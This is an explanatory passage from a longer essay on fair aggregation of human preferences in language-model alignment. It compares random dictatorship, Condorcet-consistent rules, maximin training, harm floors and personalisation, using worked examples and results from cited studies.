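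The loss is unbounded only as a ratio. In the proof, as in this example, the best possible total is small because most of one group's gain would be the other's loss. On four real datasets, Wojtowicz and colleagues found losses of 16% to 42%. But the 17 points each minority member loses are a serious problem for anyone who wants proportionality in order to protect minorities. A group can get exactly its share of the decisions and still suffer badly if the other decisions matter much more to it than to anyone else.

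### What pairwise comparisons leave out

The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues might suggest that developers can carry out random dictatorship with the data they already have. Kim and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when there are three or more responses and the data are pooled pairwise comparisons. They give an example of two populations that such data cannot tell apart:

| Ranking, best first | Share in population 1 | Share in population 2 |
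|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, A, C | 1/3 | None |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | None |
| C, B, A | None | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. Any method that uses only these figures must treat the two populations identically. Random dictatorship treats them differently, giving B a probability of one-third in the first population and zero in the second.

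Kim and colleagues also show how much proportionality can be lost because of this missing information. Suppose there are M responses and every pairwise comparison splits evenly. Nothing distinguishes the responses, so the safest choice is to give each a probability of 1/M. But half of the population might rank one response first while the other half ranks it last. The first group should get its favourite with probability 1/2 but gets it with probability only 1/M, which is a PPA level of 2/M. No method based on pairwise comparisons alone can guarantee a higher level for every population. With ten responses, the best guarantee is 0.2.

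The losing group in this worst case is half of the population, not a small minority. A group with 5% of the population whose favourite was one of the ten responses would get it 10% of the time, twice its share.

The two papers are consistent because they study different problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the system choose between two responses at a time. The share of people who prefer one response is then also the share who rank it first, so the comparison provides all the information the rule needs. This fits the 2/M limit, which equals 1 when M is 2. Their construction also uses each person's own preferences, which pooled data don't contain, and it matches people's expected welfare, not the probability of each favourite response.

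A developer could avoid the limit by showing each annotator all M responses and asking for a favourite, since random dictatorship needs only first choices. This is easy with five responses, but no annotator could read every answer a language model might write.

### Using each response's worst result

Kim and colleagues' method does as well as it can with pairwise data. It compares each response with every alternative and finds the lowest share of people who prefer that response. It then gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest share. The lowest share is a sensible estimate of the share of people who rank the response first, because those people prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't be larger.

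Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, A, C, and 5% rank them C, B, A.

| Response | Share who rank it first | Worst head-to-head result | Probability under the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60%, against B | 57.1% |
| B | 35% | 40%, against A | 38.1% |
| C | 5% | 5%, against A or B | 4.8% |

The worst results add up to 1.05, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The 5% minority gets 95% of its proportional share. RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning would both choose A every time. The developer can calculate a guarantee without knowing anyone's first choice, because the PPA level is always at least 1 divided by the total of the worst results, or 0.95 here.

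The guarantee weakens as the total grows, and near-identical responses alone can make it grow. The next table applies the formula to the two groups in the running example, on the assumption that people split evenly when they compare two near-identical versions.

| Responses on offer | Probability of a response the minority wants |
|---|---|
| One majority response and one minority response | 5% |
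| The same two, plus a compromise that everyone ranks second | 4.8% |
| Ten near-identical majority responses and one minority response | 1.0% |
| One majority response and ten near-identical minority responses | 34% |

Random dictatorship would give the minority 5% in every row. The formula can't do this because each near-copy of the majority's response wins half of its comparisons with the other copies, so the formula treats it as if up to half of the population might rank it first. Language models often generate near-copies, so a developer would have to group equivalent responses before applying the method.

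The method isn't fully strategyproof either. In the second row, the minority could raise its response from 4.8% to 5% by pretending to rank the compromise last. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a population share of w can't raise its favourite above (w + 1)/2 by lying. For a 5% group that limit is 52.5%, which is weak protection, but the limit is far lower when few other people like the group's favourite. If the favourite's worst result is 5%, lying can't raise it above 5%.

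### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and calculated how often each method would recommend each film. They also measured the win rate, which here is the chance that a random person prefers the recommended film to one picked at random from the 20.

RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, but both had a PPA level of 0. The proportional method reached a PPA level of 0.49 with a win rate of 59.9%, so even the worst-served group got about half of its share. Misreporting preferences also helped a group less under the proportional method. It raised the probability of the group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and 0.09 points under the proportional method when that was set to lean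 somewhat towards popular films.

An 18-point drop in the win rate is large, but much of it probably reflects how widely tastes in films vary. With a single majority response and a single minority response, as in the running example, the win rate falls only from 72.5% to 70.3% when the system becomes proportional. Representing a small minority lowers the win rate only slightly because the system seldom departs from the majority's choice.

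For their language model tests, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One test used ten questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. Two others used the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca-GPT4, a public dataset, and two simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of the population. In one, the groups wanted answers at different levels of expertise. In the other, one group wanted a friendly style and the other an unfriendly one. The win rate here is measured against the model before fine-tuning.

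| Test | Measure | Most proportional setting | Setting closest to majority choice | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| | PPA level | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| | PPA level | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| | PPA level | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The method beat DPO on proportionality in all three tests, but only slightly in the expertise test. None of the trained models came close to perfect proportion. With two groups that want different kinds of response, the formula should give a PPA level of 1. If the 20% group was the one served worse, it got the kind of response it wanted about 3% of the time in the expertise test and 10% in the style test.

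Some of the shortfall may be measurement error. GPT-4.1 classified the responses in these two tests, and Kim and colleagues think its mistakes obscured the effect of the setting. That can't explain the shortfall in the colours test, where they read the probabilities directly from the model and still found a level of only 0.088. So the training itself probably loses much of the effect that the formula predicts. Kim and colleagues call their results initial evidence that the method can scale, but they didn't test a group as small as 5% in the two larger experiments.

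### Proportion or the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a language model should always return the Condorcet winner if one exists, because it best reflects the population's preferences. If there isn't one, they favour a different lottery, the maximal lottery, which Nash learning approximates. The maximal lottery also handles near-copies of a response better than Kim and colleagues' method, because adding them doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses.

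No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some positive fraction of its share. With two responses, the Condorcet winner is the majority's favourite, and always choosing it leaves the minority with nothing. Kim and colleagues' adjustable setting can therefore only serve one aim better by serving the other worse. If 95% of people prefer one response and 5% prefer the other, the minority's response has a probability of 5% when the setting is 0, about 2.1% when it is 1, and 0.06% when it is 5.

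Requiring strategyproofness also limits majority rule. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that a strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, a probability of at most 2/m, where m is the number of options. Random dictatorship guarantees it no probability above zero when there are enough options and voters. The more strictly a strategyproof rule avoids options that every voter ranks below the same alternative, the closer it has to be to random dictatorship.

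Proportional influence helps minorities whose views most people reject, but it can leave a minority much worse off if its first choice is everyone else's second choice. Suppose 475 people rank three responses A, C, B, another 475 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 50 put C first. C beats each of the others by 525 votes to 475, so a rule that follows the Condorcet winner always selects C. Random dictatorship selects C only 5% of the time.

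### Is a lottery an acceptable way to decide?

The most common complaint is that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". They suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may involve such decisions. They also mention the procedural concern that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than a stranger's.

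Random dictatorship also produces lower average satisfaction than a majority vote. In Brandt's example of three people who split two to one, a person's average probability of being satisfied is 2/3 under a majority vote and 5/9 under random dictatorship. In the running example, the figures for a disputed question are 95% and 90.5%.

One reply is that a less random rule would have to give something else up. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that any rule that respects unanimity and leaves little to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial. Gibbard's definition of strategyproofness is very strict, since it rules out gains from lying even for people with implausible preferences. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that a weaker definition doesn't always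 help. Suppose a rule only has to deter lying by people who value their first and second choices almost equally, and never picks an option if everybody prefers the same alternative to it. If 950 of 1,000 people put the same option first, the rule still can't guarantee that option much more than a 95% chance.

A better reply is that an AI system makes many small decisions as it answers millions of questions, while a country has one president at a time. Brandt notes that the probabilities can be read as shares of time or money instead of as a gamble, and the rota described above works this way. Zeckhauser's objection remains strong for choices that can't be divided like this, such as whether to release a model at all.

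Drawing a person at random also means acting on rare and extreme views. If a system settles a million disputed requests a day with separate draws, one person in 1,000 decides about 1,000 of them. A developer can remove dangerous responses from the list before anyone votes without making the rule less strategyproof, but then whoever draws up the list decides which minority views are too extreme to count. Excluding every response with less than 2% of first choices would avoid that judgment but would leave every 1% minority with no say. It would also give people a reason to lie, since supporters of an excluded response would do better to vote for their second choice.

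Random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer to its lottery. Gibbard proved that with at least three options, any strategyproof rule without a fixed dictator sometimes produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. Suppose a third draft of the satire is almost as funny as the majority's favourite and moderately respectful. Nobody ranks it first, so it never wins. Yet both groups would prefer it to the lottery if the majority valued it more than 95% as much as their favourite and the minority valued it more than 5% as much as theirs, assuming each group places zero value on the other's favourite.

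Few compromises meet the majority's condition when the minority is small, but when the two groups are equal, a draft worth just over half as much to each side as its favourite would be enough. The problem is therefore worse in evenly divided populations. Developers can reduce it by looking for such compromises before the vote and offering them in place of the more extreme drafts, though that again gives power to whoever prepares the options.

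The remaining difficulties come from making a new draw for every answer. Two users who ask the same disputed question would get different answers 9.5% of the time. Within one conversation, the system might defend a position in one reply and reject it in the next. The developer could prevent this by storing one draw for each question, but related questions would still get conflicting answers unless they shared a draw.

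Users could also keep asking until they get the answer they want. A minority user has a better than even chance of seeing the minority's answer within 14 attempts, while a majority user who gets the minority's answer will usually get the majority's on the next try. If everyone did this, all users would end up with their own group's answer, regardless of the 5% share. That may be harmless when an answer affects only the person who asked, but it matters more when the system decides something that affects others, such as whether to remove a post.

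Storing the draw stops users from getting a new one by repeating a question, but not by rewording it. To prevent that too, the developer would have to apply one draw to a whole topic. With 50 topics, a 2% minority would then have a 36% chance of losing all of its disputes.

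## Protections that do not depend on a group's size

Suppose landlords ask an AI system to write advertisements that will put off tenants of a particular religion. The religion's followers are 1% of the population and want the system to refuse. Everyone else is happy for it to help. Under a proportional lottery, the system refuses one landlord in 100. The tenants would hardly notice the difference from majority rule, and if they have a right not to face discrimination, this is a strange way to protect it. Giving each group a share of the decisions makes sense when groups want different things, but it makes much less sense when one side would suffer serious harm.

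### The case for and against ignoring numbers

In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) give the milder example of a student union choosing paintings for its office. If most members love pop art and the president follows the majority, a few members end up in an office they detest. The maximin rule instead judges each possible decision by how it treats the least satisfied person.

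In the running example, this rule gives each side 25 of the 50 disputes, because any other split leaves one side with fewer. The split would be the same with one dissenter against 999 people. Botan and colleagues observe that this kind of compromise doesn't change when one side gains members.

The maximin rule differs from a rule that tries to make everyone equally satisfied. In one of their examples, two people can choose between a decision that gets one answer wrong for one of them and three wrong for the other, and a decision that gets four wrong for each. The maximin rule picks the first decision, while a rule that minimises the gap between them picks the second, which is worse for both.

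The main objection is that one person could overrule 999 others on 25 questions. That is more power than group-aware consensus gives a detected group, which gets a near-veto. Majority rule at least counts everyone equally, and maximising total welfare weighs a benefit the same whoever receives it. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

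Maximizing total welfare can also protect a small group that has a lot at stake. In the landlord example, refusing is best overall if the refusal matters more than 99 times as much to each follower as the advertisement matters to each other person. That could easily be true when the followers risk losing a home. But the developer would have to measure those stakes, and the followers would lose this protection if their numbers fell far enough. People who believe in a right to equal treatment usually don't think it depends on total welfare.

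### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the maximin idea to language models. Their method doesn't need group labels:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, then repeats the sorting until the groups settle.
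4. During training, it finds the group that the language model currently serves worst, adjusts the model to raise that group's score, and checks again. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies.

In one test with 60 simulated users in two equal groups, the algorithm sorted every user correctly by the fourth round. A 5% minority would be harder to find. If the developer allows only two groups and the majority is itself divided, splitting the majority may improve predictions more than separating out the minority. Polis has the same difficulty.

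Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the minority's size, but only for ordinary training with a single reward model. The win rate below is how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Majority to minority | Choices the reward model predicts for the majority | For the minority | Minority's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 52.0% |
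| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 45.1% |

Once the majority is twice the minority's size, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Max-min training achieved a win rate of 60.0% for the same minority, but on data in which the groups were equal in size, so the fair comparison is with the 52.0% in the first row. With only 50 test prompts, that gap could partly be chance.

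A smaller test did use unequal groups, with an 80% majority that wanted positive film reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is encouraging, but the two wishes were compatible, and groups that want opposite answers to the same question can't both get their way.

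Mukherjee and colleagues later tested max-min training on much smaller minorities and compared it with their own shared-features method. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted detailed, Socratic explanations. The table shows how well the results suited the minority. With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, max-min training would have scored about 0.81 on films and 0.42 on mathematics.

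| Minority share | Films, max-min | Films, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Group size still affects the result, even though the max-min objective doesn't include it. Sharing features recovers part of the loss when the minority is small, but in the mathematics test it did slightly worse than max-min training once the minority reached 15%. The mathematics scores are erratic, with a 5% minority doing worse than a 1% minority under max-min training, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

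*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise recommends keeping groups' preferences separate when learning rewards, on the grounds that later corrections don't fix the cause of the problem. The study used controlled data with groups fixed in advance, so it doesn't show whether a developer could find a small group in real data.

Max-min training also requires identifying the worst-off group, which ordinary reward scores can't do reliably. The scores are inferred from people's comparisons, which show only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well, but could make a badly served group look like the best-served one.

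### Harm floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring everyone's welfare from the same zero point, random choice. The developer maximises total welfare while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. The minimum could be zero, so nobody does worse than under random choice. It could instead limit each person's loss to some fraction of the most they could gain, or match what they would get from random dictatorship. Setting the minimum as high as the system can guarantee to everyone gives the max-min solution.

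Setting a floor provably gives the same result as maximising a weighted total in which the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum count for more.

In the running example, a floor of zero gives the minority nothing, because the 50 agreed questions already give its members as much as random choice would, even if they lose every dispute. To guarantee the minority ten wins in disputes, the developer would have to guarantee everyone 60 answers. Even then, all ten wins could concern tone, and the landlords could still get their advertisements. A floor on total welfare lets gains on one question make up for losses on another, whereas a right normally doesn't.

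A welfare floor of zero matters when the groups are further apart. Suppose a 5% minority's value vector is 150° from the majority's, so the two groups disagree on 83 of every 100 questions. The table assumes two features, with cases spread evenly in every direction. Welfare again runs from −1, when every question goes against a group, to 1, when every question goes its way.

| Rule | Minority's welfare | Majority's welfare | Average over everyone | Disputes the minority wins |
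|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare, no floor | −0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| Random dictatorship | −0.77 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 5% |
| Floor at the random-dictatorship level | −0.77 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 6.3% |
| Floor of −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Floor of 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Highest possible floor (max-min) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 50% |

If the floor is set at what the minority would get under random dictatorship, where a lottery picks one person to decide, the minority does exactly as well as under the lottery and the majority does better. The majority gains because a system with a floor gives the minority the wins that harm the majority least, while the lottery sometimes gives the minority a win that harms the majority a great deal.

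Stricter floors impose large losses on the majority. Raising the floor to zero raises the welfare of 50 people by 0.85 points each and lowers that of the other 950 by 0.50 points each. The minority's values then count as if it made up 46% of the population. The same is true for a minority of one person, whose values would count 865 times as much as anyone else's. The floor would then halve the welfare of the other 999 people.

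Floors for individuals can make the system useless. If three people's value vectors point in three evenly spaced directions, the only way to keep all three at zero or above is to leave each at exactly zero, as random choice would. With 15 features, just 16 people whose values differ in the right way can force the same result. A developer could set floors for groups instead, but a group's average can hide members who do much worse.

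Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a less demanding constraint, which they call public spirit, that allows people to lose something as long as society gains enough in return. If each person must accept a loss of up to a third of the average gain, the minority in the table ends up at −0.21 and the majority at 0.67. If the permitted loss equals the average gain, the constraint has no effect, and the minority stays at −0.85. They also describe a limit on how much everybody else can lose to accommodate one person, which would reduce the influence of the people a floor protects.

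### Floors in four sets of real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these methods using people's choices about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send surplus food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which of two language-model responses is better. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which factors count in favour of an option but disagreed about how much each factor counts. The other two datasets contained more direct conflict.

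The published results on harm come mostly from the language-model data. Maximising total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship would each leave some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than random choice would. Harm floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level at all three levels tested. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, though the researchers plot this loss without giving a figure. A few people whose floors were binding accounted for most of the loss, and removing one of them from the population would make everyone else better off.

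The harmed annotators may not belong to a minority group. Scattered individuals with unusual tastes would produce the same pattern as a small group with shared values, and the case for protecting them may be weaker if they object only to formatting, such as bullet points.

Some of them may not have unusual tastes. The next table shows how well each dataset measures people's preferences. For the last column, the researchers randomly split each person's answers in half and used each half to estimate how much that person's participation affects everyone else's welfare. A correlation of 1 would mean the two estimates matched perfectly.

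| Type of choice | Comparisons per person | New choices predicted correctly | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 0.90 |
| Surplus food | 45 | 79.5% | 0.46 |
| Self-driving cars | 69 | 60.1% | 0.08 |
| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 0.39 |

A floor gives the most extra weight to people whose estimated values differ most from everyone else's. When the estimates are this noisy, theirs are also the most likely to be wrong, so a developer could end up redesigning a system around someone's careless answers.

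Averaging over a group reduces noise. If 50 people share the same values, the random error in their average is about a seventh of the error for one person. But the developer has to know who the 50 are, and the features have to capture what they care about. The language-model data had 15 features, which could easily omit a concern specific to 1% of people. The floor would then protect the group only on matters the features measure.

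### Exaggerated claims of harm

Floors protect a minority against one kind of manipulation. Under preference averaging, the majority can win every dispute by misreporting its values. But it can't push the minority below a fixed floor this way, because the floor depends only on what the minority reports.

The minority, however, has a strong reason to exaggerate. Suppose the group at 150° claims to be at 170°, almost directly opposite the majority. With a floor of zero, the system moves closer to the group, raising its true welfare from 0 to 0.34 and lowering the majority's from 0.50 to 0.17.

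People could also overstate how strongly they feel. With a floor of −0.5, a group that doubles all its reported weights appears to suffer twice as much, so the system has to keep the group's true welfare above −0.25. The developer can prevent this by limiting each person's loss to a fraction of their own best possible outcome, since doubling the weights doubles both the loss and the limit. This doesn't stop people from exaggerating how far their values differ from everyone else's.

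Botan and colleagues prove that no maximin rule, meaning one that always does the best it can for the least satisfied person, is strategyproof in general, so people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that max-min training isn't strategyproof either. A developer could ask for evidence of harm, but then someone has to judge the evidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors has a lot of power, but add that developers already distribute harm, though less openly, when they choose who labels the data for RLHF.

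### Giving different users different answers

Many disputes disappear if the system doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. One user can get irreverent satire and another a respectful version. Each minority member then wins all 50 disputes in their own conversations, however small the group is, and the majority loses nothing. If everyone uses the system equally often, 5% of all answers follow the minority's values, so the outcome is also proportional.

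The developer still has to learn what each user wants. Guessing from a user's religion or nationality would misjudge many people, and recording who belongs to a small minority could put its members at risk. Letting users choose from a few preset styles is safer, but a 1% group may find that none fits.

Personalisation can't settle decisions that people share. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* mentions an AI assistant that helps a family plan a holiday. The family takes one trip, even if its members would have chosen different ones. Likewise, only one patient can receive a particular kidney, and a self-driving car can't follow its passenger's values without affecting pedestrians.

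The chapter also raises the problem of "nosy preferences", which are preferences about what happens to other people. Some members of a religious minority may want the system never to mock their religion, even in other people's conversations. Honouring that wish would let 5% of people control what the other 95% can read in private. Many people would reject that control over private jokes but accept it over content meant to incite violence against the group, so the developer has to judge how much an answer affects people outside the conversation.

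Personalisation does not help the tenants described at the start of this section. The landlord is the user, so a system that follows the user's values would write the advertisement. To protect the tenants, the developer has to restrict what the system will do for any landlord, whatever share of the population the tenants make up.
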